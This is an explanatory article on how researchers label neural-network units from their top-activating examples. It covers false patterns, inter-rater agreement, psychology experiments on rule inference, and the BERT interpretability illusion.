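# How people label neurons from lists of top examples: false patterns, disagreement and overconfidence

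## What it means to label a neuron from its top examples

A neuron is one small part of an artificial neural network, and researchers often describe what it does by labelling it from its top examples. They run many inputs, such as sentences or photographs, through the network, pick out the few that make the neuron most active, and sum up what those inputs have in common in a phrase such as "legs of animals". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks perform their computations. Those computations come from training rather than from code written by hand, and they take the form of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers.

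In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call looking at a component's top examples the simplest way to form a hypothesis about what activates it. They also give several reasons to distrust this method, including that people project their own concepts onto the network and that the method produces plausible descriptions even for arbitrary parts of the network.

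### Units, activations and exemplar lists

A unit is one measurable component of a network. The simplest is a single neuron, which multiplies each number from the layer before it by a fixed weight, adds up the results and passes on one number, often after setting negative totals to zero. That number is the unit's activation on that input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly as any function that turns the network's input into a single number. This includes a channel of an image network, which is one pattern detector applied across the whole picture, and a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. A language model's input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has a separate activation at each token.

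Write f(x) for a unit's activation on input x. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), the paper behind an automatic labeller called MILAN, represents a unit by the set of inputs that activate it strongly:

E = {x ∈ X : f(x) > η}

Here X is every possible input and η is a threshold. Nobody can inspect all of E, because for an image network it is drawn from every possible image patch. So researchers run a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by activation and keep the top k as the exemplar list. MILAN keeps 15 images per unit and highlights the regions where the unit was most active.

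Keeping the top k inputs amounts to raising the threshold η until only k inputs clear it. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 inputs and one in a hundred clears the original threshold. Then 1,000 inputs belong in E, but a list of the top 15 shows a labeller only the 1.5% that activate the neuron most strongly. The label can also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported that neuron 221 of the language model BERT seemed to be about song titles in one collection of text and about historical events in another.

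### From list to label

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied 160 units of a 16-layer language model, drawing 10 at random from each layer. For each unit, they computed the activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", then "I love", then "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Each unit had one annotator, a graduate student in language processing, who looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes, described each pattern in words and marked which prefixes showed it. The student also classed each pattern as shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

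For one unit in layer 13, the top examples included a sentence about tornadoes that breaks off after "between 3 pm and 7", one about weekend tolls that stops at "until", and one about a building's opening hours that stops at "from 11:00 am to". The label was that the text ends with a time range, and all three snippets seem to fit it.

The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the snippets fitted some pattern. The units may detect these patterns, but a pattern needed only three matches in 25 snippets, which is easy to reach for a reader whose task is to find matches. Geva and colleagues argued that three matches would be unlikely among random sentences, but they didn't test this by giving the students random sentences.

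A labeller who concludes from the snippets that "this unit detects time ranges" has to infer that the inputs share a property, that the property causes the activation, and that the unit responds to nothing else. The labeller can check only the first of these by reading the list.

The causal step is easy to get wrong because a list contains only correlations. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the example of a unit that fires for cartons but gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. Geva and colleagues made a partial check of causes by deleting the first, the last or a random token from the top 50 snippets of 1,600 units and measuring how the activation changed. Deleting the last token had a larger effect than deleting the first, though less so in the upper layers, which fits the many lower-layer labels of the form "ends with this word". This check does not test the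 label of any particular unit.

A list of top examples cannot support the claim that the unit responds to nothing else, because it leaves out everything that activated the unit less.

Readers of a label also tend to assume that the unit responds wherever the property appears. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this on units whose labels named a topic or meaning. The units missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English, and nothing in the labels indicated this.

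A label based on top examples also doesn't describe how the unit affects the network's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that activates on words about cats but, when amplified, pushes the model towards words like "cute" and "lovely". Among units with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of what to study, whether a single neuron or a larger group, is itself a hypothesis. If the computation is spread over many neurons, a perfect label for one of them may explain very little.

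### Units with several facets

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated kinds of input, called facets. One unit in the MILAN paper responds to dog faces and cupcakes. Both facets were in its list of top examples, but the automatic labeller missed the cupcakes. The paper's human annotators were told that the images "might show several different things". A facet that produces weaker activations can be missing from the list altogether.

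Polysemantic neurons are a large part of the reason why researchers now work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active components at a time. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, set out the standard form. In slightly different letters, let a be the list of activations at one layer. An encoder turns it into a much longer list z, and a decoder tries to rebuild a from z:

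z = σ(Wₑ(a − b₁) + b₂)

â = W_d z + b₃

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are constants and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is large when the reconstruction is poor. The right-hand term is large when z has many or large nonzero entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If training goes well, only a few entries of z are active on any input. Each entry is a sparse autoencoder feature. Like any other unit, it has an activation on every token, an exemplar list and, usually, a label. Researchers hope that each feature has a single facet, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that sparsity is not a good proxy for interpretability, so each feature needs to be tested.

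### Two errors that look alike

Apophenia means seeing a meaningful pattern that isn't there. The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word in 1958 when writing about the early stages of schizophrenia, but it now also covers everyday beliefs, such as a gambler's belief that a run of reds makes black more likely. A labeller shows apophenia when she finds a theme in ten sentences that have no more in common than any other ten.

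Another error is to label a unit with a pattern that is really in the list but does not describe the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example in which a unit responds to pets and the dataset consists of six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The top three are the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits all three, but it wrongly implies that the unit also responds to the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Perhaps the most common test, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, is to have raters judge only whether the label fits the top examples. On that test, "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect score.

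People often treat these errors as one, but they need different remedies. A second reader has a fair chance of exposing a theme that the first only imagined. She won't catch the errors with "animal" or the cat in the carton, because she will see the same thing and agree. Bolukbasi and colleagues separate the causes of misleading labels. They attribute some of the problem to annotators who see patterns that may not exist, and the rest to narrow datasets and the way BERT places similar sentences close together.

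Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants, and it can accompany either error. A labeller who is rightly certain that the pictures all show cats can still be overconfident that the unit responds to cats.

### Control sets, agreement and prediction

A control set contains either random inputs or the top examples of a meaningless unit, such as a random direction, shown to raters in the same format as real exemplars. Bolukbasi and colleagues used both kinds. Their annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random or contained a unit's top examples. Random sentences show how often people report a pattern in material chosen without regard to any unit's activation. The top sentences for a random direction are a stricter control because they may share a real theme. If people find themes in them as often as in real neurons' top sentences,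 finding a theme is poor evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent it.

Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, independent raters give the same judgement on the same material. A raw percentage can flatter them, since two people who nearly always say yes will nearly always agree. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains it as the proportion of agreement after the removal of chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

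Say two raters judge whether each of 100 lists contains a pattern, and each says yes to 90. They both say yes to 82 lists, both say no to 2 and disagree on 16, so they agree 84% of the time. But two people who said yes to 90% of lists at random would agree on 82% of lists (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is barely better than chance. If each rater had said yes to only 50 lists, with the same 16 disagreements, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

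The calculation bases chance agreement on each rater's own rate of saying yes. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* also presents a definition that treats each rater as tossing a fair coin, and under that definition both pairs score 0.68. Kappas from different papers are comparable only if the papers define chance the same way.

The label "cat" on the carton unit can be tested by asking raters to predict which new inputs activate the unit. This can reliably expose the error, while control sets and agreement between raters can't. In a forced-choice task, the rater picks which of two inputs activates the unit more, so guessing scores 50%. A rater who accepts the label "cat" will wrongly choose a cat on a sofa over an empty carton. The simulation score is a finer-grained version of this test. A rater, usually a language model, predicts activations from the label alone, and the score is commonly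 the correlation between predicted and real activations.

If raters also state how sure they are, the experimenter can measure calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches the share of their judgements that are correct. A rater who claims 90% confidence on each of 40 choices and gets 26 right is 65% accurate, and so overconfident by 25 percentage points.

### Who writes the labels now

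Language models write most of the labels. Karne worked with sparse autoencoders that have 16,384 features at each of the 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, or about a million features in total. For MILAN, three people described each unit, and each took roughly 30 seconds. At that pace, labeling a million features would take some 25,000 person-hours. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, uses labels that models such as Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet wrote after reading top examples.

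*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a recent version of the procedure. One language model reads up to ten top examples of a feature, plus five from each quarter of the feature's range of nonzero activations, and writes a one-sentence label. Including weaker examples gives the model some chance of seeing a facet of the feature that is absent from the top ten. A different model then receives only the label and a text excerpt, and judges whether the feature fires there. The excerpts come from articles that were not used to write the label.

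Researchers still use human labels and ratings to check those from models, usually on a small scale. Liu and colleagues had two researchers rate 40 features without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. For *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, three people repeated the model's labelling and judging on 30 features. They matched the model on 97.3% of predictions, though the correlation between human and model scores was lower, at 0.74. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants tried to name what two image features responded to, using five top images for each. The session took 25 minutes on average, and the researchers then excluded participants whose answers for both features were missing or very unspecific. This was sensible for their purpose, but it may also have excluded people who made an honest attempt and found no clear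 theme.

The human judgments used to check labels also contain errors. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked paid online workers whether a clear concept, such as "lizard", was present in a picture. About 13% of the answers were wrong. If a concept appears in one picture out of a hundred, that error rate produces about 13 false sightings for every picture that contains it.

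## Experiments on how people infer a rule from a few examples

Psychologists studied how people infer a general rule from a few examples long before anyone labelled a neuron. Participants often noticed a real pattern in the examples but wrongly took it for the whole rule. The tasks used numbers, vehicles and imaginary people instead of neurons, so the results can suggest which mistakes labellers are prone to, but not how often they make them.

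### Wason's number task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them these followed a simple rule. To find the rule, each student wrote new sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and learned after each one whether it followed the rule. Wason asked the students to announce a rule only when they felt "highly confident". A student who announced a wrong rule could keep trying, for up to 45 minutes in total.

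The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students announced the correct rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced anything. Nearly all the wrong rules were too narrow, and the most common was that the numbers go up in twos. One 19-year-old tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and all three sets followed the rule. She wrote that "these numbers can hardly have any other connection" and announced that the rule was adding two. She announced two more wrong rules and gave up after 45 minutes.

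The 22 students whose first rule was wrong had tried only 3.7 sets on average before announcing it, compared with 8 for the students who were right first time. Fifteen of the 22 never tried a set that was inconsistent with the reasons they had written down. For 18 of the 22, the reason they gave for their first set became at least part of the rule they announced.

Wason didn't use a confidence scale, so calibration can't be measured in any detail from his results. But he had asked the students to wait until they were highly confident before announcing a rule, and 22 of the 28 first announcements (79%) were wrong. The 13 students who announced just one wrong rule seemed considerably surprised to hear it was wrong. This looks like overconfidence, though the instructions also asked for as few sets as possible, which may have hurried some students. Wason also conceded that some may have been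 thinking of number puzzles that have only one right answer.

Hearing that they were wrong helped ten of those 13 students, who gave the correct rule at their next announcement. Others held on to their idea, and three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was new. A labeller working from a list of top examples usually isn't told when a label is wrong.

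### When testing positive cases works

The students in Wason's experiment mostly tested sets that they expected to follow the rule. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this positive testing. Whether it is a mistake depends on how the student's guess relates to the true rule, so they thought it too simple to conclude, as is common, that people look for confirmation when they should be trying to prove themselves wrong.

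If the guess is "goes up in twos" and the true rule is "goes up", positive tests can never reveal the error, because every set that fits the guess also fits the true rule. Wason deliberately designed his task this way. If the true rule had been "three even numbers", testing 1, 3, 5 would have revealed the error at once. If it had been "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have revealed the error, because any set that breaks "goes up in twos" also breaks "consecutive even numbers".

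People seldom know which of these situations they are in, so Klayman and Ha worked out which test is more likely to expose an error. Let t be the share of all cases that really have the property. A positive test exposes an error with probability z⁺, the share of cases fitting the guess that turn out to lack the property. A negative test, on a case that doesn't fit the guess, exposes one with probability z⁻, the share of such cases that turn out to have the property. If the guess covers about as many cases as the truth does, then

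z⁺ ≈ z⁻ × (1 − t) / t

When the property is rare, the fraction on the right is large. Suppose a unit responds to 1% of images, its label also fits 1%, and half the images that fit the label leave the unit inactive. Someone who tests images that fit the label will find a counterexample about every second time. Finding one among images that don't fit will take about 200 attempts, because the images that activate the unit without fitting the label are scattered among the other 99%.

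So positive testing is a sensible default for rare properties, and sparse autoencoder features are designed to activate rarely. The advantage can disappear when the guess is much narrower than the true rule, or when most cases have the property.

Klayman and Ha also use "positive testing" to mean checking whether cases already known to have the property fit the guess. Reading an exemplar list is a test of this sort. It can show that a label is too narrow, since an exemplar may not fit, but it can't show that a label is too broad, because inputs that fit the label without activating the unit are never on the list. The list therefore can't rule out "animal" as a label for Oikarinen and colleagues' pet unit. Even the check for narrowness is weak, since the list omits everything that activates the unit less strongly. A labeller who stops at the list has carried out only half of the strategy that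 Klayman and Ha defend, which also involves finding new inputs that fit the label and checking whether they activate the unit.

People did much better at Wason's task after a small change to its wording. In a version that Klayman and Ha describe, the experimenters called sets of numbers that followed the rule DAX and all other sets MED, instead of right and wrong. Participants then treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on both. A similar change to neuron labelling might be to ask people to describe the inputs that leave a unit inactive as well as those that activate it, but this is speculation based on a number puzzle.

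### Random draws and top examples

In some circumstances a narrow guess really is the better one. Suppose someone draws n examples at random from a concept h that has |h| members. Each member has a chance of 1/|h| of coming up on each draw, so the probability of the examples is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as they all belong to h, and zero otherwise. Researchers who model learning as Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence, call the resulting preference for small concepts the size principle.

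Exactly 100 of the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 are squares. Someone draws 49, 2,500 and 8,281 as examples of a concept. If the concept is "square numbers", the probability of this draw is (1/100)³, or one in a million. If it is "any number up to 10,000", the probability is (1/10,000)³, or one in a trillion. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of squares by 100, so three examples multiply them by a million. Even a person who started out thinking "any number" a thousand times more likely should now think "square numbers" a thousand times more likely.

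All of this assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the concept. If a learner picks the three numbers herself and asks whether they belong, she gets three yeses under either concept, so the factor is 1. The same was true of the sets Wason's students made up, so a run of yeses gave them no reason to prefer "goes up in twos" to "goes up".

The original 2, 4, 6 may have looked like stronger evidence for the narrow rule than it was. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, 96 sets of three go up in twos and 161,700 simply go up, so a random draw of 2, 4, 6 would favour the narrow rule by a factor of about 1,700, but Wason didn't draw it at random. His results don't show whether any student reasoned like this, even loosely. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made random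 sampling explicit, though not consistently.

Exemplar lists break the same assumption. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures of animals, 1,000 of them dogs, and a unit's top 15 pictures are all dogs. A labeller who treats these as random draws from whatever activates the unit will conclude that each picture favours "dogs" over "animals" by a factor of 10, or 10¹⁵ in total. But researchers picked the pictures because they had the highest activations. The top 15 will all be dogs whether the unit responds only to dogs or responds to every animal but most strongly to dogs. Both hypotheses predict the list almost perfectly, so the total factor is about 1. Adding the next ten pictures won't help if both hypotheses predict that those will be dogs too.

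The list is strong evidence that the unit does not respond equally to all animals. It is also good evidence about what activates the unit most, so a label that claims only that is well supported. But it is very poor evidence about where the unit stops responding.

This is an argument from probability, not an experimental finding about neuron labelling, and labellers may be more cautious than it implies. One remedy it suggests is to draw examples at random from all the inputs that activate the unit above some threshold. Fifteen dogs in a row would then be strong evidence that most of those inputs are dogs. The labelling procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* partly does this by adding examples from each quarter of the activation range.

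### Explaining past the exceptions

Asking a labeller to say what a set of examples has in common may affect what she notices. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013) with 240 people who learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, Dax and Kez. Every vehicle had its own colour, so people could memorise that the red one was a Dax. The types also followed a pattern, with one suited to cold places ("drives on glaciers") and the other to hot ones ("used on safaris"). For half the participants, two of the ten vehicles broke this pattern. After each guess, participants saw the right answer, then either explained why the vehicle might be of that type or said aloud whatever they were thinking.

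When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained failed to sort all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. Explaining did not cause this harm when the pattern was reliable. In both versions, people who explained learned more about the climate features and less about the colours. They had looked for a general pattern at the expense of the individual cases.

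The second experiment had 164 participants, who learned which of ten imaginary people gave often to charity. This time the comparison group expected to explain later, so both groups had equal reason to think there was something to explain. Explaining again increased errors only when the patterns had exceptions, and people who explained still made more errors on the exceptions in the fifth and final round.

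Some evidence suggests that the harm fades. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found in *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* that it shrank over four rounds of an earlier version of the charity task. However, those participants saw the right answer after every guess, unlike a labeller reading a list.

People who explain also seem to want a single rule, even when a rule with an exception would work perfectly. In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo showed participants eight creatures, some of which ate flies and some crabs. Habitat was an easy clue that predicted every creature's diet if one remembered that newborns were the exception. Snout direction was harder to notice but had no exceptions. Participants who explained found the snout rule more often than those who just wrote down their thoughts, and the habitat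 rule did not clearly stop them from looking for it. The first of the two experiments was somewhat inconclusive because the effect was not significant among participants whose exceptions were newborns.

Searching for a single rule worked for these creatures because there was one to find. A polysemantic unit may have none. The correct label for the MILAN unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes is a list of both, and a labeller who wants one neat phrase has a motive to treat the cupcakes as noise. Ignoring a stray picture is sometimes right. Williams and colleagues note that ignoring exceptions may help when the data are noisy but the pattern is real, and that they designed their tasks to reveal the harm it can do. It is not known how often labelling resembles those tasks.

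### Do language models see more connections than people?

The tasks so far all contained a real pattern, so they are weak tests of apophenia. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested it more directly in people by giving annotators random sentences. Language models now write most labels, and *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on three tasks adapted from psychology.

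In the community task, participants read 39 statements about animals in two groups and chose which group to take a teammate from. The larger group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportions were identical. The investment task had the same structure, with good and bad news about two companies. In the third task, participants rated how likely it was that two events were connected, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant "uncertain". In one story, emails between your boss and a coworker surge the day before you learn that you won't get a promotion. Between 91 and 99 people completed each task, and the researchers collected about 100 answers per task from each model.

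| Task | Neutral answer | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 50% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 50% | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rated the events as connected (1 to 7) | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

The models leaned in the same direction as people on all three tasks, but further. On investment the gap was small, and some models showed no lean towards the larger company. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect but did not remove it. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the results may not hold for current models, although newer models were not consistently better. The rating for connected events was 4.44 for GPT-3.5 and 6.24 for GPT-5.2.

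This may not all be an illusion. Someone who starts with no opinion about either group and applies Bayes's rule will estimate that 67.9% of the larger group's deeds are good, against 66.7% of the smaller group's, because there is more evidence about the larger one. If forced to choose between the groups, they can reasonably pick the larger one every time, even though the difference is tiny. A model that picks the larger group in 95 answers out of 100 may therefore be acting on a very small estimated difference.

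One control by Mai and colleagues makes this innocent explanation less likely. They gave the larger group a slightly worse record than the smaller one (16 good deeds and 8 bad, against 9 and 4), and all four models in that test still preferred the larger group. The share of good deeds differed by less than three percentage points, so this is evidence of a bias towards the better-documented group, but not of a large one.

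The story task has a weaker baseline, because a surge of emails just before a promotion decision could reasonably count as some evidence of a connection. The models did respond to stronger evidence. The four models in that test gave ratings of about 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection and above 6.6 when records confirmed it. They overreached mainly when the evidence was ambiguous, as it is for a model labeling ten loosely related snippets, though Mai and colleagues did not test models on that task.

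They did label some units themselves, to study what happened inside three of the models. GPT-4o suggested a category for each sparse autoencoder feature from its top tokens, and two experts then chose categories independently. Under the guidelines, the experts were to categorize each feature by its primary function, even if it activated on several types of token, and could choose "Uncategorized" when the evidence supported no single reading. They agreed on 84.2% of features, with a kappa of 0.79. Both could refer to GPT-4o's suggestions, which may account for some of that agreement.

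## Blind annotation of sentences that activate BERT neurons

Bolukbasi and colleagues read the top sentences for BERT's neuron 221 in three datasets and found what looked like a different pattern in each. The neuron seemed to be about song titles in one dataset and historical events in another. Each list would have led to a plausible label, but a labeller who saw only that list would have had no sign of the other two patterns.

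The neuron may respond to several topics, or people may see themes that aren't there. Almost any direction in BERT's activation space, even a meaningless one, might also produce neat themes like these. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a blind experiment that helps distinguish these explanations.

### The experiment

BERT turns a sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and the "neurons" in this experiment are single positions in that list. A random direction is a sum of the numbers at all the positions, each multiplied by a random weight, so there is no particular reason to think the network uses it.

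Annotators judged 87 sets of ten sentences. In 25 sets the sentences were the top ten for a neuron, in 33 they were the top ten for a random direction, and in 29 they were chosen at random. Two annotators from a pool of six read each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not which kind of set each was. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences to count.

The percentages below are from the paper, and the counts follow from them.

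| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 (0%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Real neurons did no better than random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that in this setting a convincing description does not distinguish a neuron from a random direction. But the samples are small, so the results are compatible with a true advantage for neurons of 15 percentage points or an equally large disadvantage.

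Annotators often saw patterns in sets of random, unrelated sentences. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets (52%). Annotators said yes in 19 of their 58 individual judgements, so a researcher working alone would find a pattern in about one random set in three. Requiring two people to both see a pattern reduces this to about one in seven.

The number of patterns reported also depended on the annotator, ranging from an average of 0.56 per direction to 1.6, almost three times as many. With only six annotators, replacing one or two of them could have changed the percentages noticeably. It is unclear why the paper's breakdown of the annotations adds up to 204, since 87 sets with two annotators each would give 174.

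### Agreement beyond chance

The annotators agreed on whether there was a pattern in 92% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 62% of the random-sentence sets. The paper doesn't give kappa, but the counts are enough to calculate it. Different pairs of the six annotators judged the sets, so the calculation below uses the same rate of yes answers for everyone.

For neurons, the annotators said yes in 42 of 50 judgements, or 84%. Two people who said yes at random at that rate would agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of the sets. Kappa is therefore

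κ = (0.92 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.70

The same calculation gives −0.10 for random directions and 0.14 for random sentences.

Kappa for random directions was −0.10 even though the annotators usually agreed. They said yes 91% of the time and never both said no to the same set, so there was almost no variation from which to calculate kappa. If chance agreement is set at 50%, as with tossing a fair coin, the values become 0.84 for neurons, 0.64 for random directions and 0.24 for random sentences. The −0.10 therefore doesn't show that people perceived the random directions' sentences less clearly than the neurons'.

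The kappa of 0.70 for neurons also depends heavily on the three sets in which neither annotator found a pattern. If one annotator had seen a pattern in just one of those sets, kappa would have dropped to 0.50.

The value for random sentences is more informative because the annotators gave a real mix of yes and no answers. If two people each said yes independently 33% of the time, they would both say yes to about 3 of the 29 sets, and the annotators did so for 4. So when one annotator saw a pattern in random sentences, the other usually didn't. This supports using a second reader to catch imagined themes.

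All these figures measure whether annotators agreed that a pattern exists, not whether they agreed on which pattern. Two annotators who wrote "sentences about money" and "sentences containing numbers" would count as agreeing. Agreement on labels could therefore be much lower than the agreement in the table.

### How often chance produces a pattern

An annotator who reports a pattern in random sentences may be describing one that exists. For example, three of the ten sentences may mention food. The mistake is to treat the pattern as evidence of how the sentences were chosen.

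Suppose 5% of the sentences in a dataset mention food. The probability that at least three of ten random sentences do so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.0115

or 1.15%. That sounds safe, but the annotator isn't looking for food in particular. She would be just as happy with three sentences about travel, three that contain a date or three that express a doubt. If there are 50 independent properties that she would accept, each found in 5% of sentences, the probability that at least one of them turns up three times is

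1 − (1 − 0.0115)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.44

Chance alone would then produce a pattern in 44% of random sets. The number 50 is only illustrative, and real properties overlap, but about 34 such properties would produce the annotators' actual rate of 33%.

This model doesn't fit everything they reported. The patterns that annotators found in random sets covered 5.05 sentences on average, but a property found in 5% of sentences will appear in five or more out of ten only about once in 16,000 sets. The annotators must have used broader properties, counted loosely, or both. A property found in 30% of sentences, such as a mention of a person, would appear in at least five of ten random sentences 15% of the time.

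Requiring a pattern to cover five sentences instead of three would help a lot against narrow coincidences, lowering the 44% in the example to about 0.3%. It would help much less against broad properties, which is a reason to check how common a property is in the whole dataset before using it as a label.

The same arithmetic applies to Geva and colleagues, who accepted any pattern that covered three of 25 text snippets. A property with a 5% base rate passes that test by chance 13% of the time. With 50 such properties, at least one is almost certain to pass. This weakens their argument that three matches would be unlikely among random sentences, though it doesn't make their labels wrong, since their snippets were top examples, not random ones.

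### Why random directions have themes

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for the misleading labels: each dataset covers only a narrow slice of English, BERT places similar sentences close together, and annotators make errors.

Annotators reported a pattern in 84% of neuron sets and 91% of random-direction sets, but in only 33% of random-sentence sets, so annotator error can't be the main explanation. If they would have found a pattern in a third of the sets with no real theme, and never missed a real one, then about 76% of the neuron sets and 86% of the random-direction sets had a real theme. The patterns also covered more sentences in the top sets, an average of 6.8 compared with 5.05 in the random sets. Imagination and coincidence account for some of the patterns, but in most cases the sentences probably did have something in common.

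It may seem odd that the top sentences for a meaningless direction should share a theme, but this follows from the way BERT arranges its embeddings. Write a sentence's embedding as x = c + e, where c is the average for sentences on the same topic and e is whatever is peculiar to this sentence. Its activation for a direction with weights w is then

f(x) = w · c + w · e

where the dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. If sentences on the same topic lie close together, e is small, and they all have roughly the same activation. A topic that happens to lie far along the direction will then supply many of the top sentences.

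Imagine a dataset with 1,000 topics and 100 sentences on each. Suppose the topics' average activations along a random direction follow a bell curve, and the sentences on each topic vary around their average by a fifth as much as the averages vary among themselves. Most of the top ten sentences will then usually come from one or two topics. An annotator who labels the list with one of those topics describes it correctly, and the direction does give that topic high activations, but she has no evidence that the network uses the direction to represent the topic.

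Clustering explains the success of random directions, but neuron 221's apparent meaning changes between datasets also because each dataset is narrow. If one dataset has many sentences about songs and another has almost none, the topic furthest along the neuron's direction can't be the same in both. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the datasets. Some of these may be coincidences like those found in random sets, so the average number of real themes is probably a little lower.

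Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar dataset effect in an image network. Human labellers could not have imagined this one, because the labels came from NetDissect, a program that gives each neuron the concept from a fixed list that best matches its strong activations. They labelled 123 neurons twice, using a different collection of annotated pictures each time, and 60 neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

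Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether these neurons had two facets, one visible in each collection, and found that the match with the other collection's concept was usually below the program's threshold for a label. Some of the disagreement may still come from the collections' different lists of concepts, since the program can't assign the label "pool table" if nobody marked any pool tables. The pictures also differed, with dogs appearing in 12% of one collection and 0.5% of the other.

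One response is to draw top examples from a more varied collection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its neuron labels may avoid the illusion because its text came from the Pile, a mixture of many smaller datasets. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these datasets. The paper also studied neurons that help to predict one particular next token, which it expects to behave more consistently than the neurons in BERT. It acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

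If the three datasets that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for neuron 221 were combined, the top ten sentences might all be about songs, if those happened to have the highest activations. The labels would stop contradicting each other, but only because the other two themes had dropped out of the list. Labelling the datasets separately at least reveals the contradiction.

### Are these neurons a fair test?

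The result of the comparison with random directions may be due more to the neurons than to the people labelling them. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why some positions in a network may have no special status. If the next steps of the computation only multiply and add, one could rotate the whole embedding, mixing all the positions together, and undo the rotation in the next step. The network's output would be the same, but every position would now mean something else. On this view, there was little reason to expect a single position to be more meaningful than a random direction.

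Feed-forward neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so rotating them would change the network's output. This makes meaningful features more likely to line up with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues describe the BERT paper as a warning about feed-forward neurons, but Bolukbasi and colleagues studied positions in the embedding, so their result can't show that feed-forward neurons are no better than random directions.

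The argument from rotation isn't conclusive, even for embeddings. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mentions evidence that networks tend to store some information in individual positions anyway, perhaps because of rounding in a common training algorithm. But when the researchers compared these positions with random directions in Pythia, a later family of language models, they found no difference in interpretability. This is the closest to a replication of the main result, though language models wrote and scored the labels. GPT-4 wrote each label from five top text fragments, and GPT-3.5 then used it to predict activations on other fragments.

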